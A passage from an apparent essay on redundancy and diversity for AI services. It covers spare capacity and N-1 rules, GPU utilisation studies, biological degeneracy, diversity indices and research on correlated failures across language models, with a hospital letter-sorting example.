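The formula also shows that the N-1 limit allows too much load for a service with irregular demand. If one of three suppliers at 67% load fails, the other two can carry its share, but they then run at 100%, where the formula gives an unlimited delay. To keep the delay after a failure within ten times the service time, the other two can't exceed 90%, so all three must stay at or below 60% in normal operation.

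Real services can need more or less spare capacity than the model predicts. A supplier that spreads requests over many GPUs can run closer to full capacity, because a request waits only when all of them are busy. But requests to language models vary greatly in length, and a few very long ones can hold up the rest. *inference-fleet-sim* (2026) simulates a fleet that misses its response-time target at only 30% utilisation.

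### When running lean makes sense

Idle capacity costs money. *inference-fleet-sim* puts the cost of 24 GPU servers at between $315,000 and $1.47 million a year, excluding software, networking and staff. Keeping a third of them idle costs between $105,000 and $490,000 a year. A manager can reasonably ask whether that money would be better spent elsewhere, especially if the last serious outage was years ago.

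Whoever pays for a reserve receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a reserve costs a supplier $200,000 a year and prevents one outage every ten years. The outage would cost the supplier $1 million and its customers $3 million. The reserve then saves $400,000 a year on average, twice its cost, but only $100,000 of that goes to the supplier. A rival without a reserve can charge less and will look just as reliable in most years. Customers could pay extra for the reserve, but they would need a way to check that it exists. Competition on price can therefore leave too little slack even when every firm calculates correctly.

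A uniform rule like N-1 solves this by making everyone hold a reserve, but it can require too much. It treats a line that fails every year like one that fails once in fifty years, and it ignores what an interruption would cost. Engineers have long proposed weighing probabilities and costs instead. *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems?* (2016) reports that grid operators and regulators had not accepted any of these proposals. The obstacles included poor data, heavy computation and the question of how to divide the costs among regions and customers. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) finds growing interest in probabilistic methods but says current practice still relies strongly on N-1. For AI services, where failure records are shorter still, a simple rule may be easier to apply than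 a precise calculation.

Running without a reserve makes sense when outages would cost less than the reserve. The expected yearly cost of outages is the number per year times their average length times the loss per hour. Faster repair lowers this cost by shortening outages. At the hospital, a short outage causes significant loss only when it delays urgent letters. If the form can pick out up to 80 possibly urgent letters a day, one clerk who has kept up the skill can read them, instead of the five needed to sort all 400.

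A service also needs less slack of its own if another can easily replace it. How easily one AI model can replace another depends on the task. A second model can start immediately on a self-contained task, such as writing a referral letter. Replacing a model halfway through a long exchange with a doctor is harder. According to *ContinuityBench* (2026), the existing software that switches customers between suppliers passes on only the current request, without the earlier conversation.

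### How much AI capacity stands idle

Operators of AI services leave much of their capacity unused, largely because demand comes in bursts. *Valve* (2026) attributes low average use to the headroom that operators keep so that replies arrive on time. *MOLT* (2026) reports weekly peaks of 1.7 to 4.1 times the mean in three traffic records, and a default target of 60% GPU utilisation on one platform. *ROSE* (2026) reports that a day of real traffic, replayed on eight GPUs, used only 18.9% of their computing units on average.

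This spare capacity may be missing when a rival's customers need it. A supplier with just enough capacity for a peak of 1.7 times its average load uses 59% of that capacity on average but all of it at the peak. If hospitals and offices in one time zone load every supplier at the same hours, all the suppliers run out of spare capacity at once.

*ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4,000 GPUs at Ant Group that were assigned to some 1,000 online services, chosen because demand for them was low. About 3,000 of the GPUs handled no real requests, and the company kept them assigned for later tests or for a return to an earlier version. In an ordinary week, other work could use at most 38% of the time on the 1,100 GPUs with traffic, provided that a suspended model was ready again within about five seconds. If restarting took four minutes, other work could use less than 8%, because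 the service's own customers would otherwise wait too long.

Shi and colleagues' system assigns idle GPUs to work that can wait and returns them when the original service receives a request. This lowers the net cost of a reserve, because the spare GPUs do useful work on ordinary days. A hospital could do the same by having a model summarise old records in quiet hours and stopping that work whenever it needs the capacity for referral letters.

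Much idle capacity is harder to reach. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of Alibaba's records in which many GPUs were idle, but they were scattered over many machines or reserved by users. Use also varies between operators. *Harvest* (2026) cites average GPU memory use of 43% in a cluster that only ran models, while in another, where researchers developed them, half the GPUs used more than 75% of their memory. These figures come from single clusters and test set-ups, so they can't be added up to an industry total, and they don't show that any supplier would give its free capacity to a rival's customers in an emergency. A hospital that wants to count on such capacity has to reserve it by contract and pay for the time it sits idle.

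## The theory of biological degeneracy

Living things often manage without duplicate parts because parts that are built differently and normally do other work can stand in for one another. Edelman and Gally call this degeneracy. A spare server, by contrast, can take over only the job it duplicates. Whitacre and others have since used degeneracy to explain how organisms survive damage and still change over time.

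### Different structures, same function

According to *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, Edelman listed 22 examples of degeneracy, from the genetic code to human communication. The genetic code is the simplest. A cell builds proteins from 20 amino acids, and its DNA specifies each one with a three-letter codon. Of the 64 possible codons, 61 specify an amino acid. Most amino acids have more than one codon, and leucine has six. A mutation that turns one leucine codon into another leaves the protein's sequence unchanged.

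Antibodies are proteins that bind to particular shapes on viruses and other pathogens. Many antibodies with different structures can bind to the same virus, and each may also bind to other things. If the virus changes so that one antibody no longer fits, another may still fit. Neural circuits are a third example. Many different groups of neurons can affect the same movement, and after an injury the brain can use another pathway to produce it (Kocaoglu and Alexander, 2022, *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*).

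Edelman also claimed that natural selection both requires degeneracy and inevitably produces it. If only one structure could do each job, almost any mutation would be harmful, and few variants would survive for selection to act on. Selection acts on how well an organism functions, so it tends not to eliminate different structures that work equally well. According to Whitacre, such structures can arise when a gene is accidentally duplicated and the copies diverge, or when unrelated parts come to do similar work. These processes make degeneracy likely, but "inevitable" seems too strong, since mutations can also destroy a second structure that an organism rarely needs.

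### Copies and stand-ins under a new disturbance

Copies and degenerate parts can seem equally reliable until something new happens. A disturbance that stops one copy generally stops them all, because copies respond alike, but degenerate parts may respond differently. Whitacre gives the example of two chemical pathways through which cells process glucose, each of which can substitute for the other. If a poison blocked an enzyme that only one pathway uses, it would also block extra copies of that enzyme, but the other pathway could continue.

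The drawback is that the parts overlap only partly. The two glucose pathways do not have identical combined effects, so a cell that must rely on one loses some of the other's effects. A substitute may also be slower or less accurate than the part it replaces.

Whether a degenerate part's weaker performance is worth accepting depends on how often copies fail together. Suppose a copy restores the whole service when it works, while a degenerate part restores only 70% of it and shares 5% of the main part's failures. On average, the degenerate part restores 0.95 × 70%, or about 67%, of the service. If the copy shares 10% of the main part's failures, it restores 90% and is the better choice. If it shares 40%, the top of the range that Littlewood cites for the beta factor, it restores only 60%. Copies therefore protect better against ordinary wear, while degenerate parts protect better against disturbances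 that nobody planned for.

### Measuring redundancy and degeneracy in bits

*Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (Tononi, Sporns and Edelman, 1999) gives formulas for degeneracy and redundancy. The formulas use mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. If a lamp lights on heads and stays dark on tails, the lamp and the coin share one bit of mutual information.

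Let X be a system of n elements, O its output, and MI(A; O) the mutual information between a group of elements A and the output. Redundancy R is

R = sum of MI(single element; O) over all n elements − MI(X; O)

The first term adds up the information each element carries about the output on its own, and the second is the information they all carry together. If several elements carry the same information, the first term counts it several times, and R is the excess.

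Degeneracy D is

D = sum over k from 1 to n of [average MI(k elements; O) − (k/n) × MI(X; O)]

Here k is the size of a group, and the average covers every group of that size. If the elements contributed separate and equal shares, a group of k would carry k/n of the total information. D sums the amount by which the average exceeds that share at each group size, so it is high when small groups can do much of what the whole system does.

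Mutual information cannot show whether an element affects the output or merely varies with it. Tononi and colleagues therefore inject random noise into a group of elements and measure how much information the group then shares with the output.

As a simple example without noise, suppose three identical elements always carry the same random bit, which is also the output. Any one element is enough to determine the output, as are any two or all three. R is then 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 bits, and D is (1 − 1/3) + (1 − 2/3) + (1 − 1) = 1 bit. The table compares these copies with three other systems of one-bit elements.

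| System | MI of one element | MI of two | MI of all three | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Three independent bits, all needed in the output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Two independent bits and a third that shows whether they differ; the output is the first two | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three independent bits; the output shows whether the number of ones is odd | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

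D distinguishes the copies from three independent bits, but it gives the copies the same score as the system with a check bit, whose elements all carry different information. R distinguishes those two systems. The copies can lose any two elements and still produce the output, while the system with a check bit can lose only one. Neither formula depends on how the elements are built, so two programs that work in entirely different ways but always give the same answer would count as copies.

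The difference is clearer in larger systems. Four copies of one bit have a D of 1.5, while the check-bit system with a second copy of its first bit has a D of about 1.83. In computer simulations of neural networks, Tononi and colleagues found that degeneracy was low both when elements affected the output independently and when they all affected it in the same way. It was high when elements could have both similar and independent effects.

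### Resisting change and producing novelty

Evolvability is the capacity to produce new inherited traits that natural selection can act on. It appears to conflict with robustness, because if mutations rarely change an organism's traits, they should also rarely produce new ones.

The evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner resolves the conflict by separating an organism's genes (its genotype) from its observable traits (its phenotype). Many genotypes can produce the same phenotype. If single mutations connect these genotypes, they form a neutral network. A population can move through this network without losing the traits it depends on.

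Suppose 100 single mutations are possible in a robust genotype. Sixty change nothing visible, and the other 40 each produce a different new phenotype. In a fragile genotype where every mutation changes the phenotype, 100 new phenotypes are one mutation away, but the population can't mutate without changing its traits. The robust population can accumulate harmless mutations that bring further phenotypes within reach. If each harmless mutation adds five, the robust population's total reaches 100 after twelve mutations and continues to rise.

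Ciliberti and colleagues, whose work Whitacre describes, tested this idea on simulated networks of genes that switch one another on and off. Many changes to the connections had no effect on the pattern of gene activity. By following such changes, a search could reach networks almost as different from one another as randomly chosen ones. Very many new patterns lay close to this linked set of networks, called a neutral network, and the search's position in the set determined which of them it could reach.

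But a large neutral network doesn't guarantee novelty. In earlier computer simulations of evolution, researchers had added harmless mutations by hand, with little effect on evolvability. Whitacre and Bender then compared two kinds of robust system in a model where genes code for proteins and each protein can perform certain functions. In one kind, the robustness came from proteins with identical functions, and in the other it came from proteins whose functions overlapped only partly. Both kinds had the same total of protein functions.

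Both kinds of system withstood mutations, but the systems of identical proteins could reach far fewer new phenotypes from their neutral networks, though Whitacre's summary gives no ratio. The degenerate systems were both highly robust and highly evolvable. Whitacre reports that neither the size nor the shape of the neutral network was enough to ensure evolvability, and that only highly degenerate systems became more evolvable as they became more robust.

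The numerical example suggests why. If a harmless mutation disables one of several identical proteins, the next mutation has much the same possible effects as before, so the number of new phenotypes per step falls from five towards zero. If the proteins differ, losing one leaves a different combination, so the next mutation can have different effects.

The simulations count new phenotypes, whether or not they would be useful. Whitacre acknowledges that this count is a substitute for evolvability, because whether a trait is useful depends on the environment. The advantage in useful traits could therefore be smaller.

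### Passing spare capacity along a chain

Whitacre attributes the robustness of degenerate systems to networked buffering. A part with spare capacity can help another part even if it can't do that part's job, as long as intermediate parts can each shift to a neighbouring task.

Suppose four members of staff at our hospital handle telephone calls, appointments, records and referral letters. Each task normally needs one person, and each person knows two tasks:

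| Person | Partly overlapping skills | Copied skills |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Telephone, appointments | Telephone, appointments |
| Ben | Appointments, records | Telephone, appointments |
| Cara | Records, letters | Records, letters |
| Dev | Letters, telephone | Records, letters |

One afternoon the telephone is quiet, but there are enough letters to keep two people busy. Because their skills partly overlap, Ana moves from the telephone to appointments, Ben from appointments to records, and Cara from records to letters, where she joins Dev. Ana's free time therefore helps get the letters sorted, although she can't sort them herself.

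With copied skills, this is impossible because letters and records together now need three people, and only Cara and Dev know those tasks. Meanwhile, either Ana or Ben has nothing to do. Yet in both arrangements the hospital has taught eight skills, and two people know each task.

There are twelve ways for one task to need nobody while another needs two people. The overlapping arrangement can handle all twelve, but the copied arrangement can handle only the four in which both tasks belong to the same pair. Teaching everyone all four tasks would also cover all twelve, but would require sixteen skills in total.

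The chain moves spare capacity around without creating any, so it can't help if every task needs more people at once. It also depends on the people in between. If Ben were absent, Ana's free time could no longer help with the letters through this chain. Several people have to change tasks to relieve one shortage, and each change takes time.

In Whitacre and Bender's simulations, degenerate systems were more robust than compensation between neighbouring parts alone would explain, even though one might expect parts that behave differently to make a large system less stable. Whitacre speculates that chains of overlapping buffers account for the extra robustness.

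### How well the theory holds up

Biologists do not use the word "degeneracy" consistently. Kocaoglu and Alexander list "distributed robustness" and "functional redundancy" among its other names, and *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy* (Albert, DasGupta and colleagues, 2011) notes that some researchers use redundancy and degeneracy interchangeably. Whether two parts perform the same function also depends on how broadly one describes it. Two people may both be able to sort letters, though only one can recognise a rare disease. A comparison should therefore first specify the function and the range of conditions, as Whitacre says any claim about robustness must.

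The measure of degeneracy is also very hard to compute. The formula needs an average over possible groups of elements, and a system of 100 elements has more than 10³⁰ of them. Kocaoglu and Alexander add that observing each possible state of 100 two-state elements just once would take about 10³⁰ time steps. They conclude that the calculation is not feasible even for moderately large networks.

Researchers tested a measure of degeneracy on simulated networks of ten genes, each either on or off. At first, cutting connections between genes raised the score, although it should have left fewer ways to compensate for damage. Isolated genes never changed state, and the measure didn't distinguish them from genes whose output stayed constant because they were robust. When the researchers made every gene occasionally switch at random, cutting connections lowered the score, as expected.

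Some individual networks had negative scores, although the averages were positive. Kocaoglu and Alexander consider the biological meaning of these negative scores unclear. In the table of one-bit systems, the score is negative because all three elements are needed to learn anything about the output. But a small negative score in a simulated network could have other causes.

A simpler measure can avoid the computing problem. Albert and colleagues calculate the share of a network's connections that can be removed without changing which elements can influence which others, or whether the influence is positive or negative. In one of their examples, three of eleven connections are removable, a redundancy of about 27%. Their software can handle networks of five to ten thousand elements. However, the method measures redundancy in the wiring, so it can't show whether two routes would respond differently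 to a disturbance. For a small system such as the hospital's, it would be more practical to disable each part in turn and record what the others can still do.

Another weakness is that much of the support for the theory comes from abstract models. Whitacre calls his article an opinion paper and says some of its claims need more research. Experiments with deleted genes and damaged neural circuits provide more direct evidence that living systems can compensate for lost parts.

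It is also uncertain whether natural selection favours degeneracy for the protection it gives. Whitacre lists several other possible reasons it is so common. Degeneracy may simply be the easiest way for genetic systems to change. Or a duplicated gene may drift until each copy has lost a different function. Selection then keeps both copies because the organism needs both functions, and any protection is a side effect. The prevalence of degeneracy in nature is therefore weak evidence that engineers should copy it. Whitacre replies that degeneracy can contribute to robustness however it arose, which engineers can test on their own systems.

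### What an engineered system would need

Networked buffering works in an engineered system only if the parts have overlapping abilities that connect into a chain, they don't all depend on the same lower layer, and some of them have slack. The hospital's model, form and clerks can all sort letters. The clerks can also pass capacity on to another task if somebody else can take over their telephone calls, but the form can't, because it can only sort letters.

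The system also needs a way to detect a shortage and reassign the parts. Cells do this through chemical reactions, without a central planner. A hospital would probably use a manager or a scheduling program, which can fail and leave everyone in the wrong place. Letting staff move to the longest queue they can handle would avoid depending on either one, though several people might move to the same queue at once.

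Each part must produce results that the next step can use. If the model marks letters as urgent, soon or routine but the clerks write free-text notes, the booking system can't use one in place of the other. The hospital also has to decide in advance how much worse a substitute may perform, for example how many urgent letters it may miss.

To gain evolvability as well, the system would need an equivalent of natural selection. Managers would have to try different ways of doing a task and keep only those that work, without putting patients at risk. One way is to run a new method alongside the old one first, as NHS Lothian did with its AI system.

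Flexibility also makes a system harder to test. Ten parts with one job each have one arrangement to check, but if each part can do either of two jobs, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Whitacre notes that overlap also makes cause and effect harder to see. A hospital that wants the overlap could limit it to the few most important substitutions and rehearse those regularly.

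## Measuring diversity as variety, balance and disparity

A backup exposed to the same cause of failure as the main system survives only if it differs from that system in a relevant way, so a buyer needs a way to measure difference. Counting components is not enough, but ecologists and economists have developed several better measures, each of which accounts for something the simpler ones leave out.

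Suppose four AI suppliers sort the referral letters from all the hospitals in a small country. Supplier A sorts 40% of the letters, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. How diverse this market is depends on what we count as diversity.

### Three necessary properties

In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) compared ideas of diversity in fields from ecology to finance. He found that they all combine variety (the number of types), balance (how even their shares are) and disparity (how much the types differ), and he could think of no other important general property. He argues that each property is necessary for diversity but none is sufficient on its own.

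A community of twenty kinds of beetle has high variety, but Stirling considers it less diverse than a community with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Balance doesn't solve the problem. An electricity system that draws equally on lignite, brown coal, oil and gas is perfectly balanced, yet he considers it less diverse than an equal mix of coal, nuclear and renewable energy. (Lignite is usually just another name for brown coal, which rather helps his case. The number of types depends on how finely someone draws the categories.)

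Disparity isn't enough either. Suppose a country has three very different energy sources but gets 90% of its electricity from one of them. One could reasonably call it less diverse than a country that relies equally on three sources that are more alike, because the first country's two minor sources could replace little of the main one's output.

### Measures based on types and shares

The simplest measure of diversity is the number of types, which is 4 for the four suppliers. It would still be 4 if A sorted 97% of the letters and the others sorted 1% each.

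Simpson's index takes the shares into account. It is the sum of the squared shares:

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

This is the probability that two letters chosen at random went to the same supplier. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and Stirling notes that American regulators use it to judge market concentration. They usually square percentages, which makes the figure 3,000 here.

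The inverse, 1/0.30, is about 3.3. This is an effective number, meaning that a hypothetical market of 3.3 equal suppliers would have the same score. Effective numbers are easier to compare than most other scores. If a market of ten equal suppliers shrinks to five equal suppliers, the effective number falls by half, from ten to five, while the probability that two random letters went to different suppliers falls only from 90% to 80%.

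Shannon entropy measures, in bits, the uncertainty about which supplier sorted a randomly chosen letter. If pᵢ is the share of supplier i, the entropy is the sum of −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ over all suppliers. Four equal suppliers would give 2 bits, and the four in the example give 1.85. Raising 2 to the power 1.85 gives an effective number of 3.6 suppliers. This is higher than the 3.3 from Simpson's index because Simpson's index squares the shares, which reduces the influence of small suppliers such as D.

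All three measures belong to one family, the Hill numbers:

D(q) = (sum of pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The user chooses q, which sets how much weight common types get relative to rare ones. At q = 0 every type counts equally, so the result is the number of types. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches the effective number from Shannon entropy. At q = 2 the result is the inverse of Simpson's index. As q grows without limit, the result approaches the inverse of the largest share, here 1/0.4 = 2.5.

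The choice of q can change which of two markets looks more diverse. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, compares a bird community of four species, one of them dominant, with a community of three equally common species. He considers it legitimate to prefer the first for its rare species or the second for the balance of its common ones. The comparison also depends on q if the country's hospitals replace their four unequal suppliers with three equal ones. The effective number falls from 4 to 3 at q = 0 and from 3.3 to 3 at q = 2, but it rises from 2.5 to 3 when only the largest share matters.

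A planner who applies the N-1 criterion has a reason to prefer a high q, because the reserve has to replace the largest supplier. A regulator who wants hospitals to have an alternative when a supplier withdraws might prefer a low q, since even a small supplier may be able to grow. But a type can be too rare to matter. Leinster points out that there are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of great apes are human, so in terms of global ecology there is effectively one species.

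Leinster proves that the Hill numbers are the only diversity measures based solely on the types' shares that have certain natural properties. Relying only on shares is a serious restriction, because Hill numbers are calculated as if the types had nothing in common. The four suppliers would score 3.3 at q = 2 even if they all sold the same model under different names.

### Adding disparity

Stirling proposes a measure that includes all three properties. For each pair of types, multiply their disparity d by both their shares, and then add up the results:

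D = sum over pairs of dᵢⱼ × pᵢ × pⱼ

Researchers now call this Rao-Stirling diversity, because the statistician C. R. Rao had earlier proposed much the same sum. If every pair of suppliers is 80% similar, every disparity is 0.2. The products of the shares over the six pairs add up to 0.35, so D is 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07. Some users count each pair in both orders, which doubles the result to 0.14, so published scores may not be comparable.

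Stirling then adds two exponents, α on the disparity and β on the product of the shares. When both are 0, every pair counts as 1, so the sum is six, the number of pairs, and reflects only variety. When α is 0 and β is 1, the sum is 0.35 and reflects variety and balance but not disparity. When α is 1 and β is 0, the sum is the total disparity, 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, regardless of the shares. When both are 1, the sum is the original 0.07. Intermediate values weight the properties differently.

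A score of 0.07 is hard to interpret. In 2012, Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, extended the Hill numbers to include similarity, so that the result is again an effective number. They start by calculating how ordinary each type is, meaning its average similarity to the supplier of a letter chosen at random. For supplier A, 40% of letters went to A itself (similarity 1) and 60% to others (similarity 0.8), so its ordinariness is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.88. For B, C and D it is 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82. If oᵢ is the ordinariness of type i, then

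D(q) = (sum of pᵢ × oᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

At q = 2, this is the inverse of the suppliers' average ordinariness, weighted by their shares. The average is 0.86, so the effective number is 1/0.86, or about 1.16. The Rao-Stirling sum of 0.14 gives the same result, since 1/(1 − 0.14) is also about 1.16. If the suppliers have nothing in common, each one's ordinariness equals its share, and the formula gives the standard Hill numbers.

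| Weight on common types | Suppliers wholly distinct | Every pair 50% similar | Every pair 80% similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 4.00 | 1.55 | 1.16 |
| q = 1 | 3.60 | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| q = 2 | 3.33 | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| q without limit | 2.50 | 1.43 | 1.14 |

When the suppliers are much alike, the effective number depends almost entirely on the similarity figure and hardly at all on the choice of q. Adding suppliers wouldn't raise it much either. If all the suppliers are 80% similar to one another, the effective number can't exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25, however many there are. The beta factor sets a comparable limit on what extra copies can achieve, but suppliers that are 80% similar do not necessarily share 80% of their failures.

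Including similarity also makes the score harder to inflate. If A sold half its service under a second brand name, the number of types would rise to five and the inverse of Simpson's index from 3.3 to 4.5. Neither the Rao-Stirling sum nor Leinster and Cobbold's measure would change, provided someone recorded the two brands as identical.

Equal shares no longer always give the highest diversity. Suppose A and B sell the same model and C sells a completely different one. If each sorts a third of the letters, the effective number at q = 2 is 1.8. If C sorts half and the other two share the rest, it is 2. *Decomposing diversity into measures of evenness, similarity, and richness* treats this as a general problem in separating balance from the rest of diversity. The problem also affects Stirling's formula, even though one of his ten criteria for a good measure is that equal shares should score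 highest. However, Leinster shows that for any set of types and similarities, the same division gives the highest diversity at every value of q.

### Which differences count

Critics can object that any measure that includes disparity depends on which differences someone counts and how much weight they give each one. The 80% in the example could be based on the suppliers' training data, cloud companies, countries or the wording of their replies, and each would probably give a different figure.

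The choice can reverse a decision. Say our hospital already has one supplier and wants to send half its letters to a second. Candidate X runs on a different cloud but has adapted the same pretrained model as the existing supplier. Y has trained its own model but runs on the same cloud. If the managers weight the model at 70% and the cloud at 30%, X is 70% similar to the existing supplier and Y is 30% similar. The effective number is then 1.18 with X and 1.54 with Y. If they reverse the weights, it is 1.54 with X and 1.18 with Y.

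Stirling accepts that no single index can settle such questions, and he offers his formula as a way to explore them. People who disagree about which differences matter can each enter their own weights, then compare results to see which conclusions depend on the weights. He adds that indices that seem free of such judgements still contain them, as Simpson's index does in its choice of exponent.

In the hospital's case, the reversal is useful because it shows that the managers' disagreement over weights is about which failure they fear more. Candidate X protects better against a cloud outage, and candidate Y against a letter that the existing model misreads. A single combined score hides this difference, so the managers would learn more from a separate score for each kind of failure.

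Open weights also have a drawback, because someone who wants a particular answer can look for the weights that produce it. Stirling warns that advocates of a weak option sometimes appeal to diversity when they lack a better argument. Publishing the weights makes it easier to detect that someone chose them to get a particular answer, but doesn't prevent it. A hospital could reduce the problem by fixing the weights before it knows which suppliers have made offers.

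Diversity also has costs. It usually means giving work to options that perform less well, and it can sacrifice economies of scale, common standards and clear accountability. Stirling therefore adds the average performance of the options to their diversity, multiplied by a weight δ that represents how much the user values diversity. (His full formula also allows for options that work especially well or badly together.)

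Suppose supplier A marks 95% of letters correctly and a second supplier 90%, and their disparity is 0.2. If A sorts a share p of the letters, the total value is

0.95p + 0.90(1−p) + δ × 0.2 × p(1−p)

If δ is 0.25 or less, it is best to send every letter to A. At δ = 0.5, A should get 75% of the letters, and at δ = 1 it should get 62.5%. The managers have to choose δ themselves, but they can use the formula to see what their choice implies. A manager who insists on an even split has to value diversity enough to ignore a gap of five percentage points in accuracy.

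### Shared features instead of pairs

In *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, Alje van Dam objects that Rao-Stirling diversity and Leinster and Cobbold's measure both rely on similarities between pairs, which leave out in what way each pair is similar.

His example uses words made of letters, but it also applies to AI services that depend on outside components. Three services might each depend on three components. In one arrangement, all three use the same login provider, and each has two components of its own. In the other, each pair of services shares a different component, and each service has one of its own. In both arrangements, any two services share one of the five components they use between them, a similarity of 20%. Every measure based on pairs therefore gives the two arrangements the same score.

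Van Dam instead compares the diversity of all the features with the average diversity within one type, using the Hill number at q = 1 for both:

diversity of types = (effective number of features overall) / (average effective number within a type)

Each service has three components, so the divisor is 3. If all the services share one component, the effective number of components overall is 6.24 and the result is 2.08. If each pair of services shares a different component, the effective number is 5.67 and the result is 1.89. Three services with no components in common would score 3.

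He then splits this figure into three factors, variety × balance × disparity. Balance is the effective number of types divided by the variety, and disparity is the remaining factor. For the four suppliers at the start, variety is 4 and balance is 3.60/4 = 0.90. Suppose that A and B rent computers from one cloud company and C and D from another, and that this is the only feature of interest. The clouds carry 70% and 30% of the letters, which gives a diversity of 1.84. Disparity is 1.84/3.60 = 0.51, so sharing clouds cuts the market's effective diversity by about half.

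Van Dam also applied the method to American census data from 1850 to 2010, using the occupations in each industry as its features. The number of industries stayed between about 120 and 140. The effective number rose from around 10 to around 80 by 1960 as workers spread more evenly over the industries, and then fell. But once he allowed for shared occupations, diversity declined from about 10 to about 4 by 2000, because industries employed increasingly similar mixes of workers. Anyone who looked only at variety and balance would have concluded that the economy was diversifying for most of that time. The same could happen in a market for AI if more companies entered it with increasingly similar models.

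The first objection also applies to this method, as van Dam acknowledges. Features other than occupation might have shown an increase. The method also needs more data than one based on pairs, which he recommends when data are scarce. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, separates the three properties differently, using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, for balance.

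A higher score on van Dam's measure doesn't always mean better protection. Suppose each component in the example fails independently 1% of the time, and a service stops if any of its three components fails. When all three services share one component, they all stop together about 1% of the time. When each pair shares a different component, all three stop together only about 0.06% of the time, because that takes at least two failures. The second arrangement is much safer for a hospital that can manage with any one service, but van Dam's measure gives it a lower score because it contains fewer distinct components. Pairwise measures give the two arrangements equal scores.

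### Which disparity matters for language models

An organisation can avoid some of this guesswork by testing which differences go along with separate failures. Tieman and Markou (2026) did this with 38 language models, which form 703 pairs, in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested whether differences in how models write ordinary text predict differences in the mistakes they make elsewhere.

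They collected repeated answers from each model to 100 open-ended prompts and measured the distance between each pair of models in two ways. One was distance in meaning, using a separate program that converts each answer into a list of numbers so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists.

The other measure uses file compression. A compression program shortens text by exploiting patterns in it, so two texts with the same patterns take up less space when compressed together. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, the distance between x and y is

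(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two answers each compress to 1,000 bytes and together they compress to 1,500, the distance is (1,500 − 1,000)/1,000 = 0.5. The distance is close to 0 for identical answers and close to 1 for answers with no patterns in common.

This distance partly reflects how often a model uses certain characters, such as bullet points. To remove that effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each answer, measured the distances again, and subtracted the part of the original distance that the new distances predicted. The remainder depends on how the models order their text. Tieman and Markou interpret it as a sign of differences in the processes that produce the text, though they cannot observe those processes directly.

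They then gave all the models ten sets of test questions with known answers, five times each. For every pair of models, they took the cases in which at least one was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, adjusting for chance agreement. They compared the ranking of pairs by distance with their ranking by shared errors, adjusting for the models' capability. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that the most distant pairs always shared the fewest errors, and 0 would mean no relationship.

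| Distance between models | Rank correlation with shared errors, allowing for capability | Also allowing for the other distance |
|---|---|---|
| Compression, after the shuffling adjustment | −0.148 (−0.245 to −0.050) | −0.216 (−0.309 to −0.122) |
| Meaning | −0.019 (−0.108 to 0.070) | 0.160 (0.074 to 0.246) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. Models that were further apart by compression shared fewer errors, and with both adjustments this held on all ten tests. Distance in meaning alone had no association with shared errors that could be distinguished from zero. The positive figure in the last column doesn't show that differences in meaning do harm, because the two distances are closely related (rank correlation 0.789) and little variation in the distance in meaning remains once the compression distance is held constant.

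The effect is modest, since a correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in rank. The difference is clearer at the extremes, where the chance-adjusted rate of shared errors was 0.167 among the closest pairs by compression and 0.086 among the most distant. Even the most distant pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

The 703 pairs are also weaker evidence than 703 independent pairs would be, because each model appears in 37 of them. When Tieman and Markou accounted for this by resampling whole models, the interval excluded zero on only four of the ten tests. The overall interval in the table reflects variation among the tests, so a different selection of models could shift the result more than that interval implies.

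Without the shuffling adjustment, greater compression distance went with slightly more shared errors. Tieman and Markou had a reason for the adjustment, but other researchers should confirm a result whose sign depends on it. They used only one compression program for the main analysis and left repeating it with other programs to future work.

The study was observational and covered only pairs of models. It didn't test whether a group of models chosen for their distance from one another makes fewer mistakes. As with the three services that share components, results for pairs alone don't show how often a whole group fails together. The models also ran without the tools, memory and instructions that a hospital would add.

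The measure of shared errors counts only identical wrong answers. If one model marks an urgent letter "soon" and the other marks it "routine", both are wrong, but their disagreement would alert a clerk. The study is therefore most relevant to mistakes that a comparison of two models can't reveal. Compression distance needs no answer key, so a hospital could use it to narrow a long list of suppliers, then test the remaining pairs on real letters that doctors have already sorted.

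Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose to measure disparity by how differently the models in a pool can be made to fail. They look for the smallest number of deliberately misleading inputs that together defeat a chosen share of the models. If one or two inputs are enough, the models share a weakness, even if their makers or designs differ. If nearly every model needs its own input, their weaknesses are separate. This method does not require testers to judge which features to compare, but the result depends on how well they find such inputs. It also tests only deliberate attacks, so a pool that scores well could still contain models that all misread the same letter written in good faith.

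## Experiments in genetics, neuroscience and ecology

Biologists can remove one part of a working system, measure how well the rest functions, and repeat this for thousands of parts, which few organisations could risk. Their experiments can therefore test whether copies of a part or different parts protect the system.

### Deleting yeast genes one at a time

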